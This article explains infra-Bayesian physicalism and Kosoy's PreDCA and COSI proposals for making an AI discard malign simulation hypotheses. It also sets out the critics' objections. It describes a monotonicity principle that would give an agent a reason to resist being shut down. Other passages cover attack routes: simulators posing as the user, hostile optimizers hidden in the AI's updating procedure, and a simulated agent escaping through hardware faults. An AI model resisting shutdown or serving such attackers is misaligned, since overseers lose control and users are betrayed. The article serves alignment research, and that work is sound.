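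The other feature concerns false memories. A physicalist agent takes responsibility for a decision only if the universe has also run its code on every earlier part of the same history. Kosoy and Appel adopted this rule because an agent that can't trust its memories can't learn. The rule should also make attacks require more computation. In Matolcsi's story, short simulations of the decisive moment outnumbered the real one, but under this rule simulators would have to run the agent from the beginning.

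### How far the protection goes

Kosoy and Appel claim that attacks remain possible, but that malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They think a "consensus" algorithm, which acts only when the credible hypotheses agree, should then handle the remaining attacks. Kosoy's later alignment plan adds a filter on who created the agent.

Christiano agrees that the theory removes one advantage of malign hypotheses but doubts that this is enough, because he thinks they still benefit from the anthropic update. A consensus method fails if they have more than about 99.9999999% of the weight, so the true hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of them. Kosoy replied that only the laws of physics remain once the bridge rules are gone, and asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one doesn't. Their exchange didn't settle the main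 question, which is whether the anthropic update is a separate advantage or another form of the saving on the bridge rule.

Kosoy suspects that an agreement theorem for an AI and its user, like the one she proposed for her automaton prior, would settle the question in her favor. Ordinary learners don't share a prior, because each one's hypotheses concern its own observations, but physicalist agents in one universe could. She hasn't proved this theorem or stated it exactly. Even if it holds, it wouldn't exclude every simulation hypothesis. She thinks that if the tastes of likely simulators explained the exact value of a physical constant, it would be rational for both the AI and the user to reason about the simulators.

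The proofs so far concern the formal framework. Kosoy and Appel show that the bridge transform exists for every finite hypothesis and that, under suitable conditions, an agent that really is separate from its environment gets the same loss as in the ordinary theory. They prove no bounds on how well a physicalist agent learns, and they leave open how to define a natural Solomonoff-style prior for these hypotheses. The claim about malign hypotheses depends on what such a prior would penalize. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems but no new faults.

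An ordinary learner might discover physicalism by itself, as one hypothesis among many. Kosoy thinks this might only replace one danger with another. The hypothesis would itself be an agent with a goal, such as keeping its own weight high, that needn't match what the learner's designers want. She hasn't worked out a detailed example.

### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. A description of the universe in terms of atoms may reveal computations that one in terms of tables and chairs missed, and a still finer description may reveal more. The transform therefore always allows that more programs may be running. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by preferring that a program not run.

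Suppose a computer simulates a person in agony, which the agent's designers value at −10, and switching it off lowers the value by 1. If the agent leaves it on, the value is −10. If the agent switches it off, the same program might still be running at some level of detail nobody has examined, so the worst-case value is −11. The agent therefore never accepts that loss to stop the simulation. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse by the agent's own standards.

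This conflicts with ordinary human values. It also means that for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must be the worst possible outcome, which gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down. Extra copies of the agent can never increase its loss, because the best-off copy determines that loss.

Kosoy and Appel consider several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, or an agent may always give some probability to surviving its own death and so not rank death as the worst case. The principle may also be correct, however strange it seems. They argue that an AI that learned its user's values in this form would usually still act well, but would go wrong if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future. It might also build separate worlds for different users and overlook that Alice's world contains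 a suffering copy of Bob. They add that they may easily have missed other failures. Kosoy later called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory.

A simple repair would keep only the cases in which as few programs run as possible, but a more detailed description of the universe would then no longer reliably sharpen the agent's conclusions, and Kosoy and Appel expect that the agent would learn less well. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren proposed a non-monotonic version of the theory, in which an agent can consider it bad for a computation to run and so have a reason to switch the simulation off.

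## Can an agent detect and discard hypotheses in which an attacker created it?

In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a protocol in which an AI works out who created it under each of its hypotheses and rejects the hypotheses in which the creator looks like an attacker. Because every simulation has somebody running it, this gives designers a way to recognize simulation hypotheses, something an "atheist prior" would also need. The protocol relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside and therefore include whoever built the AI.

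A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. For each hypothesis, the AI does the following:

1. It finds its precursors in the universe that the hypothesis describes.
2. It checks whether any of them is definitely neither a human, an animal nor an earlier AI.
3. If it finds one, it discards the hypothesis as a probable malign simulation hypothesis.
4. Otherwise, it works out which precursors are human and what they want.

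The AI then pursues a combination of the human precursors' goals, taken over all the hypotheses that remain.

A cautious learner may need more queries when the malign-to-true ratio is larger, but discarding a hypothesis takes no queries. In the example of 500 and 490 bits, the AI drops the malign program despite its lead of 1,024 to 1, and the true program then has all the weight. However, the test has to be very accurate. If it misses 1% of the malign weight, the remainder still outweighs the true hypothesis by ten to one. With a lead of 2^100, it could miss only about one part in 10^30 before the remainder outweighed the true hypothesis. PreDCA therefore needs physicalism to have removed most of the lead already.

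### Telling an agent from a table

The bridge transform of Kosoy and Appel derives which programs a universe runs. PreDCA must also determine which of those programs are agents and what goals they have. For a program G and a possible utility function U, Kosoy defines

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as G's own policy).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the program at goal U, g is 10 bits. But any object, even a table, scores highly on the goal of being exactly what it is, so g alone would count everything as an agent. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length of the shortest program for U. The larger g − K(U) is, the more the program being tested counts as an agent with goal U.

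Suppose Alice makes four picks at a stall with 32 kinds of fruit and vegetables, 8 of them red, and takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. A random chooser would pick four red things one time in 256, so the goal "pick red things" has a g of 8 bits. If this goal takes 3 bits to describe, subtracting them leaves 5 bits. The goal "pick exactly these four in this order" has a g of 20 bits, but it also takes 20 bits to describe, which leaves 0. The measure therefore makes the first goal 2^5, or 32, times as probable as the second.

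One reader noticed that this measure can fail over a longer period if every sequence of actions is equally likely under the random policy. Suppose Alice makes 1,000 picks, and a 100-bit program describes how she chooses. The goal "do exactly what this program does" has a g of 5,000 bits and takes only about 100 bits to describe, while "pick red things" has a g of 2,000 bits. The measure would therefore identify Alice's goal as doing whatever her own program does.

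*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research program, presents a later measure that avoids this by comparing the lengths of programs. A policy's score is at most the length of its shortest program plus a constant, so a goal that merely restates the policy gains almost nothing. But this also limits the score of any agent with a short program. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that explicit optimizers can be very short, since it takes little code to search through every plan. Kosoy agreed, and said she regards the measure as a toy model until it also takes computing time into account. With the current measure, PreDCA might fail to detect a superintelligence with a short program, which is one of the most important agents for it to detect.

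### Who could have prevented the AI?

Agent H is a precursor of the AI under a given hypothesis if there is some policy σ such that the AI's source code would never have run had H followed σ.

In an ordinary hypothesis, an engineer called Ana wrote the AI with the help of an older coding assistant, and then started it. If Ana had abandoned the project, the AI's code would never have run, so she is a precursor. Her grandparents are precursors too, and the coding assistant is one if it could have ruined the project. An animal that could have killed one of her ancestors might also qualify. None of these precursors is a reason to discard the hypothesis, so the AI keeps it and looks for the humans among them.

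Under one simulation hypothesis, agents in another universe run a copy of Ana's laboratory and plan to falsify the AI's observations at a decisive moment. The simulated Ana is still a precursor, but so are the simulators, because the AI's code would not have run if they had used their computers for something else. The simulators are not humans, animals or earlier AIs, so the AI discards the hypothesis. It can do this before the decisive moment, even if the hypothesis has predicted every observation correctly.

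An agent whose existence depends on the AI's behavior can't count as a precursor. Otherwise, the AI could create an agent that is easy to please and treat it as the person to serve.

The definition fails when a hypothesis makes it certain that Ana starts the AI. An infra-Bayesian counterfactual keeps only the possibilities in which the supposition holds, so supposing that Ana doesn't start the AI leaves no possibilities, and the AI can't tell whether its code would run. Agents don't have this problem with their own future actions, because their hypotheses leave those open, but a hypothesis may well fix what other agents do. If it fixed the simulators' decision to run the simulation, the test would not detect them.

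Kosoy suggests that such hypotheses may take so many extra bits to describe that they don't matter. At the opposite extreme, if a hypothesis leaves Ana's decision completely open, its worst case is that the AI never exists, and the AI's observations would in effect refute the hypothesis. The test works when the AI's creation depends on how it will behave, as when Ana starts it only because she expects it to be useful. Kosoy finds it plausible that this is usually the case.

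She also proposes a repair called soft counterfactuals. The AI considers vaguer versions of the hypothesis along with the original, as long as they aren't much more complex to describe. One vaguer version might keep the laws of physics and the laboratory but leave open whether Ana starts the program. In a more precise form, the AI takes the part of its prior made up of all the vaguer versions, applies the supposition to them together, and rescales the result. Kosoy has not proved that this finds the right agents, and one of her main concerns about PreDCA is that the definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes.

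### Sorting the precursors

The AI next has to classify its precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans should count as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant. Kosoy lists possible clues, including how well an agent pursues its goals, how much computing power it has, a rough model of the human mind from neuroscience, and what people know about existing AIs. The classifier only has to find at least one malign precursor in most of the malign hypotheses, counted by weight. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because that requires knowledge from outside computer science.

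A critic of PreDCA doubted that a classifier based on a rough model of the human mind would help much. An AI that searches a vast space of hypotheses will also consider attackers who resemble humans as closely as the classifier demands. The model can describe only how humans compute, not what they are made of, because the AI would first have to recognize neurons and other physical things in whatever terms a hypothesis uses. Even a perfect classifier would not protect against hostile humans running the simulation, because the AI would keep that hypothesis and serve them too.

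The same critic questioned whether the bridge transform detects running programs at all. Suppose one program tries to prove that a mathematical theory is consistent, and another searches the theory for a contradiction. Each result determines the other, so a universe that runs only the first program would still look different if the second one's output changed. The transform might then detect the second program even though it isn't running. The critic imagined a program that simulates a person who gets an electric shock, and screams, if a computer finds a contradiction, and asked whether a universe that runs only the first program could appear to contain this person. The critic accepted Kosoy's answer that a person produces many outputs besides one scream, and that the transform detects the person only if the universe contains those outputs as well.

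Users may not be able to correct a mistake in the classification. Kosoy warns that once the AI is confident it has identified its precursors, it will defer to its users only as far as their inferred goals require. She thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could make this less dangerous.

### Singling out the user

An AI that served all its human precursors would also have to serve people who died long ago. Kosoy therefore suggests identifying its user by measuring which precursor is causally closest.

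If the AI prints one of eight symbols at random, a user who watches the screen learns which one, so the AI's action and the user's observation share 3 bits of information. A colleague who hears only whether it was a letter or a digit gets at most 1 bit. The AI's influence also has to return to it. If the user frowns, a camera shows this to the AI within a second or two, whereas a manager who answers by email may take a day. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor through whom the AI's influence returns soonest.

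The connection is weaker from the user to the AI, because the user can see every symbol the AI prints but no camera records every nerve signal in the user's brain. Kosoy proposes setting a time limit so short that only the user is likely to complete the loop, and then choosing the agent with the strongest flow of information.

The AI infers the user's goals only from the time before it could influence the user, so it gains nothing by changing the user. But it then has to reconstruct the past. A reader asked what would happen if somebody destroyed or faked the evidence. The reply was that tampering leaves physical traces, which a sufficiently capable AI could find. Nobody offered a bound on how much evidence would survive.

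### Attackers who pose as the user

Kosoy at first thought that PreDCA would still need its classifier, because a cleverly arranged simulation hypothesis might make a malign agent count as the user. She later changed the rule so that any agent whose causal loop with the AI is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user.

Suppose the limit is one minute and Ana answers the AI within ten seconds. By slowing the simulation down, for instance, simulators might read the AI's output and alter its surroundings within one second of simulated time, which would make them closer to the AI than Ana is. Under the earlier rule they would be the user, but under the new one the hypothesis has two users, Ana and the simulators, so the AI discards it.

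The critic asked whether the simulators could also push Ana beyond the limit, which would leave them as the only user. Kosoy replied that the simulation must reproduce everything the AI would see in an ordinary universe, including Ana's quick answers, or the AI's observations will refute it. The critic pointed out that the AI doesn't know every detail of Ana's brain, so the simulators could slightly delay the signals there. Kosoy answered that a slight delay, such as from ten seconds to eleven, would still keep Ana within a limit of one minute.

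Kosoy is more worried about simulations that include only a crude copy of the user. If the copy is good enough to fool the AI but too crude to register as an agent, the simulators could be the only possible user, and the AI would serve them. She suggests letting crude copies count as possible users too. Alternatively, anything able to imitate a person this well may have to be an agent with similar goals, in which case the rule already works. She says settling this probably requires more of the mathematics.

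The critic also objected more generally that the vast space of hypotheses contains so many possible attacks that no procedure people could write would remove them all. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols resist every possible attack as long as their assumptions hold, although nobody could list the attacks. The critic conceded that variety alone doesn't make a defense impossible. But cryptographers begin with an exact definition of what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. Kosoy hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of this kind but has not yet done so.

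### The agreement conjecture

PreDCA might not need to filter out malign hypotheses at all if the AI and its user always reached compatible beliefs. A malign hypothesis could then influence the AI only if the user ought to believe it too. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents will reach compatible beliefs, however complicated the translation between their points of view, under these conditions:

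1. They live in the same physical universe.
2. They are causally close enough for each to see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar utility functions, though this condition may not be necessary.

An ordinary AI and its user can disagree about simulation hypotheses, because simulators may have a reason to simulate only the AI's experience. But if the AI is a physicalist and watches its user closely, a simulation that fools it indefinitely must also simulate the user in detail. A user who is also a physicalist should then expect to have the experiences this simulation produces, and should give the hypothesis about as much weight as the AI does. Both may end up believing it, but the human is still the user in the simulated world, so the AI still serves the human.

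The fifth condition could make the argument circular. The AI learns its goals by identifying the user and inferring what the user wants. If the theorem applies only to agents with similar goals, it can guarantee that the AI will share the user's goals only if the AI already does. Kosoy says this might reduce the argument to a "useless tautology". She also thinks the problem might be solvable, by analogy with a result about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular, but Löb's theorem implies that they do cooperate.

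*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restates the conjecture without the fifth condition, for agents that start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. It connects the conjecture to a definition of alignment under which an AI is aligned if it maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it starts with the user's beliefs and can update them on additional evidence. But if an attack would also persuade a perfectly rational user of something false, the AI could satisfy this definition and still do what the attackers want.

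It is also unclear whether humans reason as physicalist agents. If they don't, Kosoy suggests an AI that treats the user's point of view as privileged, instead of its own or nobody's. The user's bridge rule would add to the description length of this AI's hypotheses, so the AI might believe simulation hypotheses that a physicalist would find unlikely. Kosoy argues that this is acceptable because the user would find the same hypotheses convincing. The AI's prior will also differ somewhat from the user's, perhaps about as much as two versions of Solomonoff's prior that use different machines. This difference eventually stops mattering if every mistake is reversible. Kosoy admits that some mistakes are irreversible, but thinks the difference may still not be critical.

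Another researcher hoped for a less theoretical solution, in which designers use the AI's motivations to stop anthropic reasoning from overturning its whole picture of the world. Kosoy replied that she could imagine using something like "antitraining" for this, but it would not be trivial. She did not explain in that exchange how it would work.

### Optimizers outside the hypotheses

PreDCA inspects hypotheses, but an AI also contains the algorithms that find and update them. Kosoy suspects that hostile optimizers can arise only through learning, not when the AI plans with hypotheses it already has. If some part of the planner also learns, such as a network that estimates the value of situations, she would count it as part of the hypothesis.

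The critic of PreDCA thought that a hostile optimizer could hide in the updating procedure rather than in a hypothesis. An ideal agent that examines every hypothesis in turn has an updating procedure too simple to contain one, but a real AI would need elaborate shortcuts. An optimizer within those shortcuts could favor hypotheses that describe the user slightly wrongly, with errors selected to change the AI's actions. Checking each hypothesis would not reveal the optimizer, because no single hypothesis would contain it.

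Kosoy replied that the AI would not rely on such shortcuts. It would use an algorithm that is proven, or at least conjectured with good support, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Researchers already have such results for some simple learning methods, like support vector machines, provided the true hypothesis is in the class. The critic said this cleared up the main misunderstanding. Another reader objected that PreDCA then solves the problem by assuming an excellent theory of learning that doesn't exist yet, and the critic agreed that a central piece is missing.

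Kosoy thinks deep learning has theoretical guarantees, although nobody knows what they are. Researchers would need to discover them and modify the method to get the guarantees they want, or invent a different algorithm. So PreDCA is a proposed remedy for a bad prior, and it leaves the faults of an imperfect search to future work.

### Attacks through the physical computer

A program can also do harm through the machine that runs it, for instance by exploiting a hardware fault. Kosoy had earlier recommended defending against such attacks with either homomorphic encryption or a rule that makes the AI choose partly at random among good actions instead of always taking the best one. PreDCA adds another defense by discarding malign hypotheses before they can influence what the AI runs. In Kosoy's model, the AI has a core that sends programs to an external computer, which she calls the envelope.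 If the core is too weak to carry out an attack by itself, an attacker needs the AI to run a program on the envelope, and PreDCA discards the hypotheses that would recommend this.

Some harmful programs may have nothing to do with a malign hypothesis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that is certain running a program never has side effects. It might simulate a malign agent out of curiosity, and the agent might escape. Kosoy therefore hopes to shape the AI's prior about side effects, using the fact that the vast majority of programs don't attack the computer they run on. The AI must be wary enough of side effects that it won't run just any program, but still willing to run enough of them to learn.

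For example, suppose the AI needs to run a billion programs. If it assigns each one an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing irreparable harm, it will expect a disaster and refuse. If the chance is 10^(−15), the total risk is about one in a million, and it can go ahead. This works if the risk is spread over programs at random, but an attacker would choose the one dangerous program. Kosoy thinks that more secure hardware would make a workable prior easier to find, and that slightly randomizing the code on each run might also help, since an exploit may depend on the exact instructions.

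In a later design, Kosoy separates the AI into a learner, a simulator on which the learner runs experiments, and a controller that acts in the world. The learner is designed to ignore the side effects of its experiments, because it couldn't experiment freely if it took them into account. She argues that this is fairly safe because the learner receives no observations from outside during training, so nothing inside it is likely to learn how to attack a computer. But agents in a malign hypothesis might not need such observations.

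### Computational superimitation

Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation in 2023 and later Computational Superimitation (COSI). Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much more effectively. The imitators in earlier sections try to act as a person would, while COSI tries to achieve what the person wants, possibly by running computations the person couldn't.

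The simplest version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* does the following for each hypothesis in the prior:

1. It identifies all the agents.
2. It identifies the user among them, and discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. It infers the user's utility function.

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the whole prior, judging the outcome under each hypothesis by the goals of the user in that hypothesis. It no longer classifies precursors as malign in a separate step. If a malign hypothesis survives with an attacker as its only user, the attacker's goals count in proportion to the hypothesis's weight. If that hypothesis far outweighed the others, the attacker's goals would again determine the policy.

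A more elaborate version also infers each possible user's prior and has all the possible users bargain over the policy. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for sharing the gains from an agreement, with the simplest version's policy as the outcome if they don't agree. An attacker who passes as a user would then take part in the bargaining. Both versions define what the AI should maximize but don't include an algorithm that could do it.

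Kosoy considers COSI the only protocol with an account of how to prevent hostile optimizers robustly, and she thinks it doesn't weaken the AI much, but she calls it "currently informal". She plans to solve the basic problems of the theory of agents first, then study a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and replace the assumptions step by step. The next stage is a model that people could conceivably build under ideal conditions, such as a halt to all other AI development and a hundred years of work. Some of the theory has advanced since 2023. Kosoy now considers the monotonicity problem apparently solved, and she has proposed a form of online learning in which the learner may give several answers at once when the evidence is ambiguous. Neither advance shows that an AI can reliably identify its user.

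In her *Shortform*, Kosoy writes that the one thing she would absolutely have to know before launching a superintelligence is that it is aligned. In 2026 another researcher worried that she and Appel might decide by themselves that they had specified alignment correctly, and then build a superintelligence based on COSI. Speaking for herself and her research organization, CORAL, Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one on COSI or a successor, but only when four conditions hold:

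1. The theory is much more developed than it is now.
2. Researchers have tested its assumptions thoroughly in theory. They have reduced them to a simple and intuitive core, worked out their consequences in detail, and connected them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
3. Researchers have also tested the assumptions in practice, by building small versions and examining them with tools derived from the theory.
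4. Waiting for stronger evidence is not feasible, because other projects are about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

She said that she and CORAL would publicly support a worldwide moratorium that also applied to them. Without one, they do not commit to waiting for academics to reach a consensus, which she expects will never happen.
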